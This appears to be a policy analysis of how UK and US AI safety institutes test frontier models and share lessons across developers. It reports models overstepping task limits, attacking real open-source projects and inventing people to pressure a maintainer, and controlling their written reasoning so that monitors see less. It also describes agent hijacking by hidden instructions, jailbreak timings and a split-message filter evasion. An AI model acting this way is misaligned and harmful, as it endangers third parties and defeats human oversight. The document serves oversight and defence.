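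Reuse is easier to see in tests of ability. By May 2026 UK AISI was giving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the same set of advanced hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A shared test lets an institute compare rivals, but neither developer learns from it how to repair a safeguard.

Anthropic seems to expect lessons to spread in other ways. It ended its 2025 account by encouraging more companies to work with the institutes and to share their own lessons more widely. Its *Transparency Hub*, a list of its voluntary practices last updated in July 2026, includes the institutes under information-sharing but describes their role as independent testing. The hub uses the term "info-sharing" for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found.

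### System cards in 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. By 2026 these cards regularly covered the institutes' tests. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a section on UK AISI's tests, as part of an assessment of whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 included two sections on the US centre's tests, one on biology and one on hacking, and a section on UK AISI's tests of hacking. These sections show that the institutes tested the models, but a developer can publish test results without changing anything in response.

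OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two sections on UK AISI's findings, but its main part has none on the US centre. The centre may still have tested the model, since OpenAI does not have to report every test.

UK AISI first tested whether Astra would stay within the limits of a task. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where it appeared to have internet access by accident. In some runs, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, so it harmed nobody.

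The second group of tests examined how easily someone could monitor Astra by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. UK AISI found that Astra could control its written reasoning far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, following instructions about the reasoning's form in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems than Sol could without writing any reasoning. Anyone relying on the written reasoning to catch misbehaviour would therefore see less.

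UK AISI also reported that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries OpenAI gives outside users were missing when Astra worked on long simulated hacking tasks. It warned that such gaps could weaken monitoring, including the monitoring it planned to do in its own tests.

OpenAI doesn't say in the 2026 card whether it restored the missing summaries, and it credits no change to either institute. It reports that its own staff found new jailbreaks and that it took measures against them. Four private firms also tested the model for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The card thus describes private contractors doing work that resembles UK AISI's in 2025. UK AISI might still have been doing similar work without publicity, because OpenAI had described the 2025 project as ongoing and not tied to any one launch.

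The institute had less time than it wanted and couldn't finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. It made no overall judgement about whether Astra could evade monitoring. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that ongoing work can go deeper than one-off tests before a launch. The published findings on Astra look more like the results of one-off tests.

### A test built from other companies' incidents

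The Astra card also contains the closest thing to evidence that an institute carried a lesson from one developer to another. UK AISI developed the supply-chain test after recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software, but the card doesn't identify whose models they were.

UK AISI also drew on other developers' incidents to interpret the results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it was sometimes right. A model that attacks only what it knows to be fake is less worrying than one that would attack a real target. But according to the card, "non-OpenAI models" in earlier security incidents had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before overstepping their limits. The institute therefore warned that Astra might make the same mistake in a realistic setting.

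OpenAI received a test and a warning, both based on what had gone wrong elsewhere. This resembles a tester passing on a lesson through its work on the next model. It is stronger evidence than the 2024 biology method because the lesson concerned an incident as well as a test method.

OpenAI may not have needed a private source for this lesson, though. Anthropic had announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. If UK AISI was referring to those, OpenAI could have read about them and built a similar test itself. The institute would then have contributed a measurement of OpenAI's model based on a public warning, which still saved the company some work. The evidence would be much stronger if the institute had known details that Anthropic never published, but that isn't clear from the card.

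The card doesn't show that OpenAI acted on the warning, either. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the findings, so a change might come later.

### How far to trust the accounts

The companies wrote every detailed account of these changes, and they have reasons to prefer accounts in which problems get fixed. In both accounts from 2025, the testers find a weakness and the company then improves its defences. Neither account describes a finding that the company disputed, a fix that failed or a report that the company ignored. Some of these probably happened in more than a year of work with two institutes.

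The institutes confirmed the work only in general terms. UK AISI said both companies had provided the deep access the tests needed. CAISI (2025) referred readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements. Both institutes also want their work to be seen as effective, so their endorsement isn't an independent check. No outside party seems to have checked the repairs or reviewed the weakness reports.

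On the day of the Astra launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarised the model's safety in seven points without mentioning either institute. In it, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That may be true, as UK AISI's results in the card don't compare Astra with Sol on this test. But a reader of the overview alone would not learn that a government tester had seen Astra attack targets outside its scope in a simulation.

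In a post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside critic thought that several of OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment were unjustified, and that some behaviour OpenAI presented as good news might be a warning sign. The critic was judging OpenAI's interpretation without access to the tests, and the post doesn't show that OpenAI misreported UK AISI's findings.

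The 2025 accounts also come from the two developers with the oldest American agreements. These two may be the most satisfied with their tests, since a company that disliked its tests would have little reason to publish an account of them. Even so, the companies would have risked embarrassment by inventing some of their more specific claims. CAISI's testers knew whether OpenAI had repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day, and both institutes knew whether Anthropic had changed its filters. The companies took no such risk by saying nothing about lessons that reached a rival, since only the institutes would know.

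## What the institutes have published about rival models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts include only what the companies chose to share. When an institute publishes its own results, even Cedar can read them. How useful they are to Cedar depends on how much detail the institute gives and whether it names the model that failed.

### Two years of tests without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 30 models the institute had tested since November 2023. The institute used benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies, and it set longer written tasks, such as planning a laboratory experiment, to test whether a model could apply its knowledge. It also ran agent tests, in which a model worked through many steps on its own, for example inside a simulated computer network. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model, and it withheld the details of the most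 dangerous tasks.

In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of hacking tasks suited to someone with under a year's experience. By 2025 they solved half, and one model had completed a task that normally takes a specialist with ten years' experience. The length of hacking task that models could handle was doubling roughly every eight months, and in May 2026 UK AISI reported that the pace had sped up. Longer attacks were harder for models, which increasingly managed the first stage of a simulated nine-stage network attack but rarely the second or third.

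Models overtook people with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher. In one study, people without scientific training who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people who had only the internet.

The safeguard results are closest to the lessons a hub would pass between developers. The testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, but the time an expert needed to find one varied greatly.

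| What UK AISI compared | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two developers' recent models | 30 minutes | Ten times as long or more |
| One model, on non-biological and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model anyone can download and a well-defended private one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

More capable models were hardly any better protected than weaker ones. UK AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much effort each developer had put into its defences.

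The institute did not say which developer's model lasted 30 minutes, though a buyer would want to know. It wrote, "We do not label specific models or companies," and called them Model A or Provider 1. It said its aim was to show trends, not to compare developers. However, it did name OpenAI and Anthropic when it gave examples of better safeguards.

The missing labels hide the models' identities better in some results than in others. Many of the capability charts place each model at its release date, so anyone who knows when the leading models came out could identify many of the points. The first safeguard comparison gives only the time between the two models' releases, six months, which is true of many pairs. Another chart plots resistance to attack against scores on a public science test for six providers, identified only by letter. Developers often publish their own scores on that test,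 so a patient rival might match some of the letters to companies.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says officials published the results to build trust and improve public understanding. The government also said that the institute's findings inform its daily dealings with AI companies and strengthen safeguards in real systems. It didn't say whether a finding about one company reaches another.

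### Rivals on the same test

In 2026 UK AISI began to name the models in more of its published results. It tests them on 96 hacking tasks at four levels, from novice to expert, and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model gets ten attempts.

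Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It also solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). By July, when the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four publicly released proprietary models had finished the simulation.

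| Model | Average steps reached, of 32 | Attempts that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 16 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading US models, July | 28.5 | Up to 7 |

Tech Jacks Solutions reported that by May, Mythos had finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished three, but it could not confirm the figures with the institute. These results don't settle which model is the better hacker, because a model that finishes three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

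UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers. The institute used 70 of the 96 tasks, with five attempts at each, so that it could compare new results with old ones. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the network simulation, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A full run cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

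OpenAI and Anthropic can read each other's results in these publications without sending each other anything. They can learn from the results how quickly abilities spread, which helps with planning, but not how either company's safeguards work, because UK AISI had the safeguards switched off or bypassed.

### Nineteen actions on the open internet

On 28 July 2026 UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which was public by 5 August, the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. The testers had left the internet open so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In ten runs an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations, 19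 times in all.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, running on Mythos 5, took most of the actions and kept pursuing the same plan. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm.

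Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. A gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents built on what others had done. In several runs the testers also worded the task wrongly, so the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed. If Mythos 5 got more than its share of those runs, that would explain part of the gap. UK AISI warned that it saw few events, in conditions that ordinary customers never get. These results are good evidence that Mythos 5 can overstep, but weak evidence of how much worse it is than GPT-5.6 Sol.

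The institute published quickly, partly because much of the lesson concerned its own mistakes, which it could admit without revealing any developer's secrets. It had not built real-time monitoring for the test, and it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

Publishing a warning doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. A week before the alert, UK AISI had reported cheating in all of its hacking tests. So its staff knew that models look for routes their testers didn't intend, but they still left internet access open.

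### GPT-6 Astra compared with its predecessor

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in its tests more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had turned off OpenAI's filters against hacking. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), gave the figures as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card for Astra had already disclosed the attacks.

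OpenAI's card had given a lower rate for Astra, 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. The two publications probably cover different versions of the test. The card had no figure for Sol, so the comparison between the two models was new. On UK AISI's test, Astra broke the limits more than four times as often as Sol, although OpenAI had claimed at launch that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. That claim may still hold for the tests OpenAI had in mind.

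Customers and rivals could thus learn something from the institute's publication that they couldn't get from the developer. However, OpenAI had already toned down its claims somewhat on 9 September, when it added to the card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

### Why the Chinese models got full reports

The US centre has written in most detail about models from China. In September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 95–100% of requests that used public jailbreaks, while the American models did so for 5–12%. The centre published a report on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in December and one on DeepSeek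 V4 Pro the next spring.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted in the letter from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST presented the DeepSeek report as a response to the plan. CAISI also reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and 7% in English.

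Publishing was also easy. Anyone can download these models, so the centre could run them on its own computers without signing an agreement or promising confidentiality. Publishing results from an unreleased American model would raise questions about trade secrets and consent for Alder's lawyers.

The government also had an interest in the centre publishing about Chinese models. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the centre's phrase "adversary AI". A poor score for DeepSeek supports the administration's case that the world should buy American, while a poor score for a partner would weaken it. Access and instructions explain why the centre could publish so freely about Chinese models, and the government's interest helps explain why it wanted to, but the evidence doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

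Some of these reports also include results for the American partners' models. The Kimi K2 report from CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 for comparison. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and Opus 4 solved 46.9%, while on another hacking benchmark the two were almost level. CAISI had therefore published a comparison of two rivals that give it access, in a report about a third company's model. Both models were already on sale, so the comparison revealed neither company's secrets. UK AISI and CAISI published the Kimi K3 assessment after the reported June 2026 order to stop publishing test findings. Its text names GLM-5.2 but gives only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

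The two institutes also measured different things. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models on its suite of benchmarks, while UK AISI put it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. A reader who saw only one figure might mistake it for the overall gap between American and Chinese AI.

### What a name costs

In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that open results help future researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek let businesses avoid unsafe products. Both benefits depend on the results naming the developers. For example, a bank choosing between Alder and Birch can't use the finding that Provider 1's model lasted 30 minutes.

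A bad result does more harm to a developer when it gets more publicity. After the July incident, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that most of the behaviour came from an agent running on Anthropic's model. But a frightening result can also make a product look powerful. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the new tools. It is therefore easier for a developer to accept hacking scores that name its model than safeguard failures that do, because the failures make the product look careless as well as powerful.

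The earlier worked example can include this effect. A developer that values feedback at 1 and expects to lose 0.5 from leaks gains 0.5 by joining an institute that publishes lessons without naming models. Suppose the institute starts naming them, and a developer loses 4 from a bad result and gains 1 from a good one. With a one-in-five chance of a bad result, a developer expects to gain 0.8 and lose 0.8 from being named, so it keeps its original gain of 0.5 and still joins. With an even chance, it expects to gain 0.5 and lose 2, so it stays out. Naming models would then drive away the developers with the weakest safeguards, which most need the tests. The numbers are invented, but with other numbers the developers most likely to get bad results would still leave first.

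An institute doesn't lose access by naming a model that anyone can download, so published work is most informative about models whose developers have the least contact with the institutes.

An institute can also describe a type of weakness without naming a product. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated way of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it shared early lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally. Such results can draw on several developers at once. A safety engineer can learn more from them than from an anonymous total, and they embarrass each company less than a named failure would.

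### What an engineer at a rival could use

Suppose Birch's safety engineer reads the Trends Report. Public jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, so the engineer can try them all on Birch's. The gap between 10 minutes and 5 hours on a single model is a reason to check whether Birch has protected biology and neglected everything else. UK AISI also pointed out that a monitoring model may miss things if it is weaker than the model it watches, which the engineer can test in an afternoon. But the report doesn't describe its hardest attack, which took over seven hours. Birch knows that someone beat a strong defence but can't check whether the same attack would beat its own.

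The incident report is more useful, because UK AISI set out causes and remedies. Birch's engineer can make testers justify internet access for each test, add monitoring that blocks an agent while it is acting, and check that every task has a legitimate solution. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against relying on detection after the event in Muncaster (2026), *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, which supports the second measure. The Astra results suggest also giving models clear instructions, which takes little effort. Astra hardly ever overstepped when its instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. UK AISI nevertheless advises testers not to rely on the model's restraint for containment.

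Birch still gets less information than the developers whose models misbehaved. UK AISI said it would keep investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts, the step-by-step records of the agents' actions. Cedar and Birch have the institute's published reports, including its October follow-up on why Mythos 5 acted as it did.

The Kimi K3 assessment gives the engineer nothing to fix, but it includes results from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported a perfect score for Astra in September. Birch can run the same benchmark on its next model before release and compare the results. If the model scores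 near Astra, Birch will know that its filters against hacking need to be ready by launch day, but it will have to design them itself.

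## Shared tools, test methods and guidance

Anyone can run ExploitBench, so Birch's engineer can use it without an agreement with a government. The institutes also give away software, tests and written advice, which may contain lessons from rivals' models.

### Inspect and the software around it

UK AISI released Inspect, its free software for testing language models, in spring 2024. Each test, called a task, starts from a dataset, a list of questions that usually come with the right answer or a description of it. The solver is the procedure that gets an answer out of the model. It may just send the question, or it may add instructions, give the model tools and let it work as an agent for hours. The scorer marks the answer, either by a fixed rule such as matching text or by having another model judge it.

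A tester who wanted to share the six-message trick would write it as a solver. The dataset might hold 50 forbidden questions. The solver would split each question into six innocent-looking messages and combine the replies, and the scorer would judge whether the combined answer was dangerous. Birch could run the task on its own model by changing little more than the model's name. If 20 of the 50 answers were dangerous at first, and only 2 after Birch made its filter read whole conversations, Birch's engineer would know that the repair worked, and roughly how well.

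In November 2024 UK AISI added Inspect Evals, a library of dozens of ready-made tests. Some come from rival developers, including OpenAI's MLE-bench, which tests models on 75 past machine-learning competitions, and Google DeepMind's hacking challenges. The developers had already published these tests, but the library saves their rivals the work of adapting them, so Anthropic, for example, can more easily run a Google DeepMind test without dealing with Google DeepMind.

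The institute has since released a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to contain them) and ControlArena, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy models. On 18 June 2026 it published its Engineering Playbook, which made public parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

Forty days later, agents in UK AISI's own tests acted against real people. By 1 October the institute was describing changes to its test environment and the work still to do. A company that had modelled its testing on UK AISI's in June would have had good reason to recheck that testing in August. Shared tools can spread weaknesses as well as lessons, the danger Thurnherr saw in shared methods.

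There is good evidence that others use Inspect, but little about the largest developers, because Ilott and Leung did not name the developers they counted as users. METR, a non-profit that tests models for several companies, replaced its own testing software with Inspect. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of outside testers that includes METR. METR can therefore use Inspect on both companies' models even if neither company runs it.

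Inspect could also carry a lesson without anyone announcing it. If a tester saw Alder's agent escape a sandbox and fixed the flaw in the toolkit, Birch would get the fix when it next updated Inspect. Inspect's code is public, so an outsider could look for fixes made soon after the institute tested a particular model, but the testers might not have recorded what prompted each fix.

### Advice on safeguards and misuse

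In February 2025, UK AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan further checks after release and explain why these measures are enough. In May, a paper applied the principles to a hypothetical developer. The developer pays experts to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort an attack takes and uses the result to estimate how much the model would help real criminals.

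NIST's drafts on managing misuse risk are broader. They advise developers to predict a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protect the model from theft, test it before release and respond to misuse afterwards. The first draft came out in July 2024, a month before US AISI signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can't have drawn on tests under those agreements. The second came out in January 2025, after the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so it could have drawn on those.

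It is hard to tell whether either document changed a company's practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks covering much of the same ground before NIST's first draft, so the lessons may have passed from the large developers to NIST. The companies to gain would be smaller ones such as Cedar, which could read in one place what their bigger rivals had worked out separately.

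The principles' influence would be easier to judge in a developer that started working with an institute after they were published. Microsoft, for example, began working with UK AISI on safeguard testing in May 2026. If its later reports set out safeguard requirements and evidence as the principles recommend, and its earlier ones did not, that would suggest some influence. A direct acknowledgement from Microsoft would be stronger evidence.

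UK AISI has also shared lessons about test methods. It found that an agent's measured ability changes when the limit on its computing is raised, so a developer that sets the limit too low will underestimate its own model. The institute could publish this without embarrassing anyone because the fault is in the test rather than in any company's product.

### Attacks that hijack agents

The US centre's work on hijacking is a clearer case of a lesson that came from one developer's model. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in an email, web page or other text the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. US AISI tested this on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office work, banking and similar jobs while attackers try to divert it.

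The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the testers' strongest new attack succeeded 81%. Attackers could also retry, and when the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A developer that tested only with known attacks, and tried each only once, could therefore badly overestimate how safe its agent was.

The institute named the model, explained the lesson and released its adapted version of AgentDojo, which runs on Inspect. Birch could read the advice and test its own agent the same week. Half a year later, the US centre's testers broke into OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, partly by hijacking it. They had probably learned something useful from their earlier work on Claude, but neither OpenAI nor the centre has linked the attack to that work.

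### DualChem

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It was the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the US centre announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules, where the same procedure could be used for good or harm.

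Scale tried the benchmark on about 30 leading models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgements of the seriousness of dual-use questions differed significantly from the experts'. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, they did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

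A safety engineer could act on that last result. If Birch's model labels a question as risky and then answers it, training it to recognise more risky questions won't help much. Birch would need to change what the model does after recognising the risk, and could test the change with its own questions.

It would have to use its own questions because Scale keeps DualChem's private. FedScoop quotes Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, as saying that models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. Secrecy keeps the benchmark reliable for the government but makes it less useful to a developer, which can't study the questions its model got wrong. Meta's rivals may also have doubts about Scale, since Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. A government institute's shared tools would look less neutral if a competitor part-owned the firm that made them.

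| What the institutes shared | Best evidence of use | What would show that a developer changed its practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | METR runs its tests on it, and UK AISI counts some leading developers as users | A developer reports a weakness that an Inspect task revealed, and its repair |
| UK safeguard principles | No developer appears to have credited them with a change | New system cards follow the principles where older ones did not |
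| NIST's misuse drafts | Large developers had similar frameworks already | A smaller developer adopts a framework that cites the drafts |
| Hijacking tests | The US centre attacked an OpenAI agent by similar means | Developers start reporting results for new and repeated attacks |
| DualChem | Scale tested about 30 models | A developer's next model refuses the high-risk questions it used to answer |

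### Why rivals accept tools more easily than findings

UK AISI owns Inspect, so no developer gives away a secret when a competitor downloads it. Each company runs the software on its own computers and can keep bad results private. In the worked example, this means the loss c from sharing is close to zero, so even a small benefit b is enough to make sharing worthwhile.

Test questions are harder to share than software because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less meaningful. Attacks are even harder to share because criminals can download them too. The institutes therefore tend to publish software and general methods but keep their most sensitive questions and attacks private.

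Birch can thus have the same tools as the testers who broke Alder's filter and still not know which attacks to try first or which odd results are worth another week of work. Experienced testers know this, but the software records little of it. It also records little about how an agent escaped when its developer thought it was contained, so developers would have to report such failures themselves.

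### The incident practices of October 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop. On 16 October the US centre, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such failures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

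The agencies defined a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. (Both terms begin with "SI" in the original, for super intelligence, the administration's current name for AI.) An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed, so the definition excludes a pure hijacking.

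The table draws on the agencies' text and on National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary.

| Stage | Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, limit them to approved network addresses, state the limits of the task and build a fast way to stop them |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness | Set severity levels, hold drills, take reports from outsiders, use independent auditors and have senior leaders accept the risk before a run |
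| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, its host computer and the network, and plant decoys that reveal an escaped agent |
| Detect | 4. Checks on the monitors | Attack the monitors to test them, and keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the model, the logs and any blocked actions, and have people and other models verify the key facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and cancel any credentials the agent used |
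| Recover | 7. Containment | Rebuild from verified copies, replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it, and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Make any report the law requires, then voluntarily tell the US centre and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses |
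| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Practice 7 also covers incidents during training. Punishing a model for a particular escape may teach it to hide the next one better, so the agencies want recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

The first practice overlaps heavily with UK AISI's lessons from July. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST said the practices also draw on the US centre's experience of testing leading models and their safeguards. That makes them one of the best examples of guidance that may combine lessons from several developers. But much of the advice is ordinary cybersecurity, and the agencies don't identify which parts came from which tests.

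The agencies warned against relying only on AI monitors, which was close to what leading developers were doing. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. If companies start reporting more human checks, the practices may be part of the reason, though the summer's incidents and pressure from Congress would also have encouraged the change.

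One piece of advice is that a company investigating an incident should cross-check the facts with a model from a different family than the one that misbehaved, which would bring rivals into closer contact. Alder could privately run a model that anyone can download, but if it wanted a stronger one, it might have to put the records of its own failure through Birch's model.

### Where the reports go

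Under Practice 9, developers send information to the government. Neither the National Law Review summary nor the NSA (2026) press release mentions any arrangement for the agencies to pass a report on to other developers, with or without names. NASA's aviation system, by contrast, issues alerts and keeps a public database. The practices also recommend that developers share lessons directly along the "value chain" of model developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers. Lessons Alder shared this way would reach the firms it works with, but would reach Birch only if Birch were one of those firms or shared a supplier with Alder.

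NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, meant for collective learning. It describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. Practice 9 is much closer to reporting, so it would help Birch only if the US centre chose to use what it received to issue warnings or improve guidance.

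No report made under the practices appears to be public. The practices were only about six weeks old at the end of November, and the agencies might keep a voluntary report confidential, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that developers have filed none. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had disclosed between July and October, and put the true number at over 80. His company sells security products, which gives him a reason to stress the danger, but the disclosed cases alone would have given the US centre plenty to compare.

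Many of them also came late. By his account, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that Gemini had committed in May. During these delays, a rival could have run the same kind of test with the same gap in its sandbox. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, so the government would learn of them sooner.

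Reports of near-misses are the most useful for prevention and probably the hardest to get, because nobody outside the company knows about the incidents. According to National Law Review, the practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, but they don't address legal privilege, which can keep a company's internal investigation out of court. A frank report might therefore help someone who later sued the company. A developer would want something like the pilots' protection from penalties before telling an intelligence agency about an escape that almost happened.

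The reports would also be hard to combine, because each company sets its own severity levels and the agencies have left a scoring system for later work. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* called for a common record of the agent's task, the limit it crossed, how its operator contained it and what followed. With such records, the US centre could tell Birch that several agents had escaped by the same route, without describing any one company's system. Participants in the May workshop also wanted common formats and coordinated ways to share information, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

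NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin, listed incident information sharing as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans a "community of interest" where organisations would exchange lessons. It already has a smaller group, Task Group 8 of its AI consortium, for organisations that build and test highly capable agents. Members of that group commented on the October practices. Both groups would bring competitors into the same discussions. Alder might describe a type of failure there that it had already fixed, but it would probably say much less about one it hadn't.

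## How the events of 2026 tested the institutes' neutrality

A developer that reports a near-miss to the US centre and the NSA has to trust officials not to use the report against it or to help a competitor. In 2026 the US government gave developers several reasons to doubt that they could, and its dispute with Britain showed how much UK AISI's access depends on it. Many of the details come from unnamed officials, so the table shows what each account is based on.

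| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the US centre's new director after four days | Press reports; the motive is second-hand |
| About April | The commerce secretary invites two White House officials to help run the centre | One unnamed Commerce official |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on testing advanced models | Public |
| By 9 June | Officials tell the centre to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources |
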